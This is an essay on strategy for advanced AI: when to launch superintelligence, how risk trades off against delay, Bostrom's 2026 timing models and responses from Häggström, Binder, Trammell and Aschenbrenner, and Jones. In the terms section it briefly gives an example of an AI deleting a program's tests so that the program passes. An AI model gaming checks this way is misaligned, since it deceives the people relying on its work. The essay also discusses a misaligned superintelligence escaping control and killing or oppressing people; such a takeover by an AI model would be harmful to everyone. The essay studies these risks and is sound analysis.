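# Strategic questions in developing advanced AI: timing, coordination and choice of pathway

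## The decisions at stake and the ideas needed to follow them

People who build or govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face three linked choices: when it should arrive, how far rival developers should restrain one another, and which technical route to take. A sufficiently capable AI could cure diseases and take over most human work, but it could also kill everyone if its developers lost control of it. Much of the vocabulary for these choices comes from macrostrategy, the study of how present decisions shape humanity's long-term future.

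Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford until it closed in 2024, first treated the three choices together in "The strategic picture", a chapter of his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). The book starts from the idea that people's survival would depend on a machine much smarter than they are, just as the survival of gorillas or tigers now depends mostly on people. The Oxford Martin School (2014) repeated this comparison when it announced the book's publication. Humans do, however, have the advantage of moving first.

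The chapter opens with science and technology strategy, meaning whether society should want a given technology sooner or later, and in what order technologies should arrive. (Putting protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones is called differential technological development.) Bostrom then compares designing an AI from scratch with whole brain emulation, which would mean scanning a human brain in fine detail and running the result as software. If several projects are close to success and the winner gains a great deal, each has a reason to skimp on safety, and Bostrom asks how far collaboration could remove that reason. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) later explained in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that developers in such a race spend less on safety research, do not delay to install and test controls, and avoid any control method that makes the system slower or less capable.

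It helps to consider the choices together because a single development, such as faster computer chips, can affect all of them. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the chapter, Bostrom expected better hardware to bring machine intelligence sooner and to let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built. He also expected it to help small projects, which he thought less likely to be careful, compete with large ones. Faster chips therefore affect the date, the route and the prospects for restraint, and Bostrom thought them bad on balance, at least for humanity's long-term future.

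### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any intellectual task a human can. A single system that could replace both a tax lawyer and a chemist would qualify. Even a very strong chess program would not, because it can only play chess.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks: it would out-research the best biologist and also out-negotiate the best diplomat. Bostrom and colleagues build an economic element into their definition, since they have in mind systems that could bring about revolutionary advances across many sectors far faster than people are used to. The border between AGI and superintelligence is vague. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, declines to draw it, on the ground that his arguments don't depend on where it lies. (They do depend on the system being good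 enough at medical research to do something about ageing, which is a demanding standard.)

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks an AI to make a program pass its tests and the AI deletes the tests, that is a small alignment failure. The fear about superintelligence is that the same sort of failure could occur in a system nobody can correct.

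Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, run and experiment with AI models. For example, a company may use thousands of chips for months to train one model, then use the same chips to run models that answer customers' questions.

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A model might find a way to train its successor with half the compute, and the successor might find a better way still. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom and colleagues consider it plausible that early superintelligent systems would quickly build more advanced ones. Progress in other technologies would probably speed up too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, conveys the scale by listing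 discoveries and inventions made between 1925 and 2025, including penicillin and the atomic bomb, and then picturing a century of such progress in a decade.

The timing question also requires distinguishing background risk from transition risk. Background risk is the chance per year of death or catastrophe that continues for as long as a technology is delayed. The usual example is an asteroid strike. Unless someone can deflect the asteroid, the chance of a strike by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029 because the exposure lasts longer, as the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out. Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe when a technology arrives, such as the chance that the first superintelligence is misaligned. Waiting does not in itself add to transition risk, and may reduce it if people use the time well. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called these "state" and "step"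 risks.

Bostrom's more recent comparison is to a patient with severe heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the chance of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation carries a much larger chance of immediate death but, if it works, gives the patient many more years in better health. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, so the patient has to decide whether and when to have the operation.

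Small differences in risk can determine whether it is safer to launch superintelligence now or to wait. Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching today carries a 10% risk of extinction and that twenty years of safety work would cut the risk to 6%. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, humanity has about a 92% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, against 90% for launching at once, so waiting is safer. If the yearly danger is 0.3%, the 92% falls to about 89%, and launching at once is safer. Nobody knows the real figures, and much of the disagreement about timing is disagreement about them.

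The EA Forum entry draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) to suggest that most existential risk comes from transitions, because human-made dangers are much greater than natural ones and tend to be transition risks. This inference seems too quick, because nuclear arsenals are human-made, yet the danger from them accumulates year by year, much as the danger from asteroids does.

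### Whose interests count

How bad delay is also depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count, while the impersonal view also includes everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom notes that roughly 170,000 people die every day. On the person-affecting view, each of those deaths counts against delay if superintelligence could have prevented it. On the impersonal view, the deaths are still bad, but new people are born and civilisation continues. Extinction is far worse on this view because it would also prevent every later generation from existing.

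The two views can disagree about when to launch superintelligence. Suppose humanity can launch it now, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone, or in 150 years, with a 1% chance. Assume also that nothing else threatens civilisation in the meantime, and that without superintelligence everyone now alive will die of ordinary causes before the 150 years are up. Launching now gives people alive today a 90% chance of whatever superintelligence can do for their health and lifespan, so the person-affecting view favours it, provided the gain in length or quality of life is large enough to justify the risk. The impersonal view favours waiting, because raising the chance that humanity has a future by nine percentage points could be worth a vast number of lives, and 150 years is a short delay by comparison.

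Most people probably give some weight to both views. Bostrom and colleagues combine both in a single policy goal: life originating on Earth should eventually reach its full potential, and progress should come soon enough for existing people to enjoy some of it. They let each actor weigh the two according to its own values. Bostrom's emphasis has varied between works. He closed the 2014 book by calling the reduction of existential risk the principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective. In the 2026 paper he adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later.

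The person-affecting view does not always favour haste, though. *Superintelligence 27* includes the objection that once people alive today have even a modest chance of living very long lives by some other means, they have much more to lose from extinction and should again be careful about trading safety for speed.

### The technological completion conjecture

Most of this strategic thinking assumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually if it is possible. This assumption is usually based on what Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called the technological completion conjecture. It proposes that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

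Bostrom argues that neglecting a technology rarely prevents it for good. If funders abandon a line of research, other fields still improve instruments and general understanding. Eventually, someone reaches the same capability by an indirect route, or the abandoned route becomes so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Today's funding decisions can therefore change when a capability arrives, but probably not whether it does.

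The conjecture is weaker than it may sound. It concerns capabilities, so a particular machine might never exist if something else does the same job, and it doesn't imply anything about whether people will use a capability once they have it. "Eventually" can also mean a very long time. People were apparently flying hot-air paper lanterns before AD 200, but nobody rode in a hot-air balloon until 1783. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a stronger version that covers every technological capability the laws of physics allow, while Bostrom's is limited to important and basic ones.

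Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. First, a capability could be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. This is implausible for AGI, since human brains already achieve general intelligence with ordinary matter, but slightly more plausible for the more extreme forms of superintelligence. Second, people could never develop the one technology that leads to a capability, even while research in general continues.

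If the conjecture holds, there is little point in asking whether humanity should ever have superintelligence, and strategy is mostly about order, speed and conditions. Order matters because a society is safer if it has good defences against engineered viruses before it has AI that can design such viruses. Speed matters because of the trade-off between background risk and transition risk. The conditions include who builds the system, under what laws, and how many competitors are close behind. Bostrom expected the results of technological completion to depend on factors like these, as well as on luck and the choices of individuals and institutions.

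Advocates of a lasting ban dispute this framing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing AI risk researchers, think superintelligence would almost certainly doom humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call on nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure that supports it and on research into better AI algorithms. In Bostrom's terms, they want to create a deliberate exception to the conjecture, in which people never develop a technology they could have developed, while the rest of science continues.

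Bostrom's point about abandoned routes is a serious difficulty for any such plan. As chips get cheaper and theory improves each year, breaking the ban would take less and less effort, so enforcement would have to keep tightening. Extending the ban to chips and algorithms is a sensible answer, because it would slow the progress that makes cheating easier. But it would also make the ban far more intrusive, and some of the relevant progress would come from fields unrelated to AI.

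The two sides are closer than they look in one respect. On Bostrom's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with help from genetically engineered geniuses. The conjecture is no objection to such a delay, since it is compatible with a wait of a thousand years. Whether governments could make a ban last even thirty years depends on politics and enforcement, and no general argument about the course of technology will settle it.

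### The position in December 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, which is at least partial recursive self-improvement. Forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they did. The "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that everyone who wrote it thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. People inside the industry now discuss such a slowdown openly. About 1,300 employees of Western AI companies, including some chief scientists and co-founders, have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing improvement in the most capable models without stopping development. Yudkowsky and Soares want a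 ban instead. Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI and pause briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

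## When to launch superintelligence if only people now alive count

On the person-affecting view, the best launch date is the one that gives people now alive the most years of good life. Bostrom (2026) works out this date in a series of models. The simplest compares launching today with never launching, and later ones allow for safety progress, impatience, quality of life and caution. He sets aside simulation theory, the moral status of digital minds and other matters he calls arcane. Most earlier work on timing also counted future generations, although Binder (2021) had noted in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles with AI than humanity as a whole should.

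### Launching now or never

Without superintelligence, the average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73. He assumes that everyone dies immediately if the launch goes badly. If it goes well, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

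Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence goes badly. Launching gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life, compared with 40 if it is never launched. These are equal when x is about 97%, so launching raises life expectancy at any lower risk. At a 96% risk, for example, the average person could expect 56 more years instead of 40, but only because of a 4% chance of a very long life.

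The general condition for launching is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are how good a year of life is before and after. With a constant death rate m, the average remaining life is 1/m years, so 40 years gives an m₀ of 1/40 and 1,400 years gives an m₁ of 1/1,400. The fraction is therefore the value of the remaining life people have now divided by the value of the remaining life they would have after a successful launch. If years after the launch are twice as good as present ones, the break-even risk rises to 98.6%.

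The high break-even risk comes mostly from the assumption that superintelligence ends ageing. If it added only 20 years, giving people 60 more years of life instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Better lives could make up some of the difference. If all 60 years were also twice as good, the break-even risk would be about 67%.

The risk in these formulas is the risk of death, which could be lower than the risk of misalignment, since Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. The highest tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be higher than the highest tolerable chance of death, "plausibly as high as 100%" under his assumptions. That figure depends on treating survival under a misaligned superintelligence as no great loss.

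### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks by a constant proportion each year, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r is a continuous rate. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

The rule for when to stop waiting follows from a comparison of gains and losses. Suppose a launch today would carry a risk p, and consider putting it off for a short while. Per year of delay, each person gains a year of ordinary life. The risk also falls by rp, and because a successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years, that fall is worth rp/m₁. On the other side, people die at the rate m₀ while they wait, and each of them loses the (1 − p)/m₁ years that a launch would have given them on average. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

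1 + rp/m₁ > m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in p shows that waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The paper's Appendix A gets there by a different route. It gives the expected remaining life-years for a launch at time t as

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch, and the second is what they can expect after it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best launch time of (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], which is the time the risk takes to fall from p₀ to p*. If the risk is already below p*, the best time to launch is now.

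For a risk that falls by 10% a year, p* is about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. Waiting that long raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910. About a fifth of the people now alive die during the wait in this model, but the average person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is 64%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch. The starting risk affects only the length of the wait. If it were 80%, people would wait 13.8 years and then launch at the same 19%.

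Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, a 50% risk falls to about 1% in 1.7 years, leaving little reason to wait longer. If it removes only 1% a year, a year's delay takes half a percentage point off a 50% risk, but 2.5% of people die in that year, each losing an even chance of a very long life. That loss (1.25 points) is greater than the gain, so the best choice is to launch at once. Waits are longest at intermediate rates of progress. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives a maximum wait of about 9.6 years, when safety work removes around 8% of the remaining risk each year.

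Long waits require a very high starting risk as well as slow progress. At 99% and 1% a year, the best delay is 35.5 years. (The paper's table prints 14.3 years for a 95% risk at the same rate of progress, apparently by mistake, since the formula gives 31.4.)

The model takes the speed of safety work as given, but funders and developers can change it, so the slow-progress result is not a reason to be relaxed about a 50% risk. In the model, raising progress from 1% to 10% a year adds about 210 years to the average person's life expectancy, which is a strong argument for spending more on safety.

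The constant death rate is a more serious problem. At 2.5% a year, more than 200 million people would die annually. The real figure, at 170,000 a day, is about 62 million, or 0.76% of the world's population, because most people alive are not close to the end of their lives. Short delays therefore lead to far fewer deaths than the model assumes. With 0.76% in place of m₀, the target risk falls from 19% to 6% and the wait from a 50% starting risk grows to about 20 years. That wait is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best date probably lies between the dates these two death rates give.

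The effect is extreme for healthy young adults in rich countries. By Bostrom's numbers, their death rate is already about equal to m₁, so p* is close to zero. If only lifespan matters, they should want to wait for as long as safety work continues to help, at least until their risk of dying begins to rise. This problem doesn't affect the 97% break-even figure, which depends only on the average number of years left.

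### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, each on top of the last. The table gives the best delay for several starting levels of risk when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| What counts | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% yearly discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
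| With later life also twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With diminishing returns as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A discount rate reflects how much less people care about things further in the future. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years of life today, and the 40 years that people already have are worth about 18. A launch then offers less than double what people have now, instead of 35 times as much. Discounting has little effect on the table, but it lowers the break-even risk for choosing between now and never from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure, the best-known number in the paper, therefore depends on people valuing a year of life in the thirty-third century as much as one this decade.

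The better life after the launch would be, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people would have to survive the launch to enjoy it, and waiting improves their odds. With 3% discounting and 10% yearly progress, the target risk never rises above about 34%, so a starting risk of 50% justifies waiting at least three and a half years, however good life after the launch would be.

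When only length of life counts, a higher discount rate means a longer wait before launch, rising from 9.4 years with no discounting to 12.5 years at a rate of 5%. But if life after the launch is twice as good, a higher rate shortens the wait, from 7.7 years at 1.5% to 5.7 years at 5%, because an impatient person doesn't want to put off the improvement.

Because of diminishing returns, an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. As Bostrom points out, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He models this by raising the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value from health economics. Doubling the total then multiplies its value by only about 1.67, so a person would need at least about a 60% chance of winning to take the bet.

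Those estimates come from research on ordinary lifespans. Applying them to 1,400 years is less reckless than it seems, because discounting has already reduced the value of those years to about 65 quality-adjusted years. Anyone who rejects discounting would need a separate reason to think that people's caution works the same way over a millennium.

In later versions of Bostrom's model, safety work speeds up once there is an AGI to study, and the best plan often includes a short pause at that stage.

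### Who should want an earlier launch

An average launch date hides large conflicts of interest. By the same formula, with a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch.

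Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch date than the models give, because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. He doesn't estimate how much earlier. He thinks poverty adds to the case for speed, because people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

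This argument depends on who counts as badly off. If people who have already lived many years count as better off, the young deserve priority, and waiting serves them better. Bostrom rejects this way of judging who is badly off with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old the stronger claim just because he has lived for less time.

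Bostrom also considers the idea that a life is complete at about 70, so that later years add little. On that view the old would gain less from longer life, the young could lose their chance of a full life, and the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom thinks the idea is appealing because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which successful rejuvenation would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value their lives highly even in poor health, but not that they would accept a large risk to everyone else's lives.

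### Trading many lives for a few

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk in his formulas to represent the expected share of the population that dies. A reader on LessWrong, where he also posted the paper, noticed what this implies. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. That averages 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 expected without a launch, so the simple model ranks the launch above doing nothing. Almost everyone would find this monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even a little about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

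In a forum reply, he said the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out diminishing returns and the distribution of benefits. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery would also produce very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to even when everyone has the same chance.

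His appeal to his fuller models helps his case only a little. With diminishing returns included, a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress still leave a risk of about 21% at launch, and a plan that was certain to kill 21% of humanity would be monstrous too. A company that decides to launch would also be imposing the risk, so "allowing progress" doesn't describe its position.

But people sometimes accept deals of this kind. A large vaccination programme may be practically certain to kill a few participants, and most people accept it because the toll is tiny, the benefit is large and participation is voluntary, while a launch at 21% would have an enormous toll and nobody could opt out.

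### Whether aligned AI would end ageing

Some readers objected that the 1,400-year figure is arbitrary, or that there is no guarantee everyone would get the treatment. Bostrom calls the figure conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent accidents and infections, and perhaps let people copy their minds into computers. On the forum he conceded that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

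In the simple model, the break-even risk remains high even if aligned AI would probably not end ageing. If there is a 10% chance that it ends ageing, and it otherwise adds 20 years, expected life after a successful launch is 194 years and the break-even risk is 79%. The model counts every year equally, so the small chance of an enormous lifespan accounts for most of the expected years. With a 3% discount rate, the same assumptions give a break-even risk of about 19%.

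The waiting rule is more sensitive to how many years of life AI would add. If aligned AI were certain to add exactly 20 years, the target risk would fall from 19% to about 6%, and a 50% starting risk would justify waiting 19.5 years instead of 9.4. So a person who expects good but ordinary medical progress from AI has reason to want roughly twice the delay.

Bostrom agrees that the best launch date would be much later if life extension could come from a source other than superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, a launch 50 years from now might be sensible, because no more people would die during that wait than would die today during a wait of under 10 years. However, he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, which several readers found strange in a paper that treats safety progress in such detail. In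 the discussion, he recommended progress in longevity medicine as a good way to make longer delays worthwhile.

Other readers pointed out that death is the worst possible outcome in these models. A badly aligned AI, or one that obeyed a cruel ruler, might keep people alive in misery. If failure meant 1,400 years of life, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the break-even risk would be about 49%, even without discounting. Nobody knows how likely such outcomes are, but any appreciable chance of them is a reason to delay longer than the formulas imply.

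### Children, humanity and consent

People care about more than their own lifespans. Bostrom considers a grandmother who would gain from an early launch but wants a later one for her grandchildren's sake. He answers that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so concern for family may favor early and late launches about equally. This seems fair for living relatives, but many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know is dead, and his calculation leaves that out.

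The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks the paper on this ground and several others. He himself cares about future generations, and he thinks most people's preferences differ greatly from the paper's focus on their own well-being. Asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, he expects ordinary people to refuse 95%, 20% and even 1%. He is also appalled that the models sometimes favour an immediate launch at a risk of 95%. (That result appears only in the simplest timing model, and only if safety work achieves nothing at all.)

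Häggström also expects the paper's narrow scope to serve as an excuse. He thinks readers will conclude that speed is good, and that when critics complain, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one view. Replying to a similar complaint on LessWrong, Bostrom accepted that people might well misuse the paper in this way. He said that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study the parts separately. The criticism has some basis in his wording. In the version on his website, he writes that it is "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls this only "plausible".

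A commenter on the forum argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people now alive, and they leave large debts to later generations. That is true, but most voters probably fall somewhere between ignoring future people and counting them equally.

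Even slight concern for future generations justifies a much longer wait. Another reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. The wait can grow this much because, near the date that is best for living people, extra delay reduces their life expectancy only slightly.

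Häggström wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he objects that the paper never mentions consent. Bostrom answered a related complaint by saying that analysing a trade-off can inform a choice without settling who should make it. He added that the actual decision will probably come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

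Both points can be true, but the comparison with heart surgery supports Häggström more. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure the operation would add years to the patient's life. Delaying superintelligence also has victims, some of whom would gladly have taken the risk. But an elderly patient who wants a dangerous operation can have it without exposing anyone else to the danger.

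## How future generations and background dangers change the best date

If future generations count too, the best launch date is usually decades later. Delay still has a downside on this impersonal view, mainly the chance that something else destroys civilisation before superintelligence arrives.

### The cost of delay when the future is very large

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much humanity loses by delaying its spread through space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. With technology that engineers have already outlined, each star could power about 10⁴² computing operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ simulated minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ per second.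 For readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, Bostrom also gives a lower estimate, which assumes only ten billion biological humans per star and comes to more than ten trillion lives lost per second.

These numbers look like an argument for hurrying. Bostrom concludes the opposite, because a delay loses a sliver of the future and extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of it, which is the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. So cutting that risk by one point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, and a utilitarian should simply minimise existential risk. (The reference entry *astronomical waste* points out that writers now often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, although Bostrom used it for the loss from delay.)

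The argument depends on assuming that the value of lives adds up across people and doesn't decline with time, though Bostrom thinks it still holds if both assumptions are relaxed somewhat. Even in 2003, he made an exception for person-affecting utilitarians. He argued that they should assume at least a 1% chance that people already alive will survive long enough to enjoy such a future, and should therefore balance speed against safety.

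A civilisation can die out while it waits, so the 10-million-year figure is not a recommended delay. The economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. At that rate, waiting about 8,700 years would add one percentage point of risk. If human-made dangers raise the yearly risk to 0.1%, waiting only ten years would add as much.

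### Weighing the risk from AI against other dangers

Binder's 2021 model finds the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival. It assumes that a successful launch ends every other threat. (If it ended only some of them, there would be less reason to hurry.) Let δ be the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence causes extinction, and x(t) the chance that a launch at time t does. Humanity comes through with probability

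P(t) × (1 − x(t))

where P(t) is the chance of lasting until t. Each year of waiting shrinks P(t) by the proportion δ, while safety work raises 1 − x(t), the chance of a successful launch. Waiting helps as long as the second change is proportionally larger, and the best time to launch comes when the two are equal. If x falls at a continuous rate r, this happens when rx/(1 − x) = δ, or

x* = δ / (δ + r)

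If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, humanity should launch when the AI risk falls to about 0.9%. Getting there from a starting risk of 20% takes 29 years. Under the same safety assumptions, the best wait in Bostrom's person-affecting model is only eight months. The longer wait raises humanity's chance of survival from about 81% to 96%. But if people keep dying at the current rate of 62 million a year, about 1.8 billion would die before the launch.

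The exact date matters less than one might think from the formula, because launching ten years too early or too late lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point.

Waiting also makes sense only up to a point. A constant background risk eventually kills everyone, so even a very dangerous launch is better than never launching. If a launch today has an 80% chance of success, waiting until background risk alone has cut the chance of survival below 80% is worse than launching today, however good the safety research is. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, that takes about 223 years.

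Binder worries that sharing safety techniques could backfire, because a government that fears a nuclear attack faces more danger each year than humanity as a whole does. If it puts its own danger at 1% a year, it should launch once the AI risk is below 8.7%. A technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could then prompt it to launch when humanity would do better to keep waiting. This harm is doubtful in the model, because the risk would have fallen to 8.7% within about three years anyway. The technique does harm only if something, such as an agreement with its rivals, would have stopped the government from launching in the meantime.

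### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more favourable to speed. In their basic model, each level of technology carries its own yearly chance of catastrophe. A world with nuclear weapons and poor defences against engineered viruses might have a high one, for example. The total risk depends on how long humanity spends at each level:

total risk = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

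Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly danger at that level, and dA/dt is the speed of progress. The chance of surviving for good is e raised to minus the total danger accumulated over time. Faster progress lowers this total by reducing the time spent at each dangerous level. Stopping for good at a dangerous level makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the yearly danger never ends. Even a return to the technology of 1924, when the yearly danger may have been much lower, would mainly make humanity live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

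This only helps if technology eventually makes the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect it will. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety. The yearly danger first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after Simon Kuznets's similar curve for inequality. In their model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if each doubling of consumption adds less wellbeing than the one before. Economists express this condition as a parameter γ being above 1, where a γ of exactly 1 means that every doubling adds the same amount. Most empirical estimates suggest that γ is above 1.

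In their simulation, the danger to humanity's survival is 0.1% a year today, a figure often quoted from the economist Nicholas Stern, and starts to fall in about 25 years. This gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving for good. A sudden jump ten years ahead in all technologies would skip a decade of danger and raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small compared with AI risk. The jump multiplies the chance of survival by 1.011, so it does more harm than good if it adds more than about 1.1% to the one-off chance of an AI catastrophe. By comparison, a ten-year delay in Binder's example cuts the AI risk from 20% to 7%.

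Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, the risk from developing new technologies. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, speed doesn't change the total risk. If rushed development is more dangerous, speed raises the total risk unless society spends enough extra on safety. They find that a good response can make faster growth safer even then, but warn that their model exaggerates this effect because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new viruses but not of protective equipment that every laboratory needs.

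In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), an article in the business newsletter 2PM, takes this to mean that caution should involve steering development, never slowing it. But in a passage that the newsletter reprints, Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that growth can be too fast for safety if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The safest growth rate could therefore be positive but lower than the current one.

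The philosopher David Thorstad objected that an early version of the model treated consumption as the source of danger, when technology is a more likely source, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper. The 2024 version links danger to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the objection doesn't apply to it.

It still assumes that policymakers respond sensibly to danger, and they may not. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes how society may never take protective measures it could afford if developers fix an AI system's values before people recognise the danger.

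In the model, all technologies also speed up or slow down together. A pause in AI development would let vaccine research and most other protective work continue, so we would lose only the protection that depends on AI. The model is therefore a much better argument against economic stagnation than against delaying superintelligence.

### How much risk faster growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. People should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because at that point the expected loss from a 1% risk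 of extinction equals the benefit of 10% growth.

How long people should use the AI depends on γ. If γ is 1, they should use it for 40 years, by which time they consume 55 times as much and have faced a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start in either case.

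Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. If it succeeds, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting, with and without a fall in the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because their value does not have the diminishing returns that limit the value of consumption. With γ at 2 and no change in death rates, even infinite consumption starting immediately would justify only a 7.1% risk of extinction. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population, and he accepts that people who disagree may want lower limits on risk.

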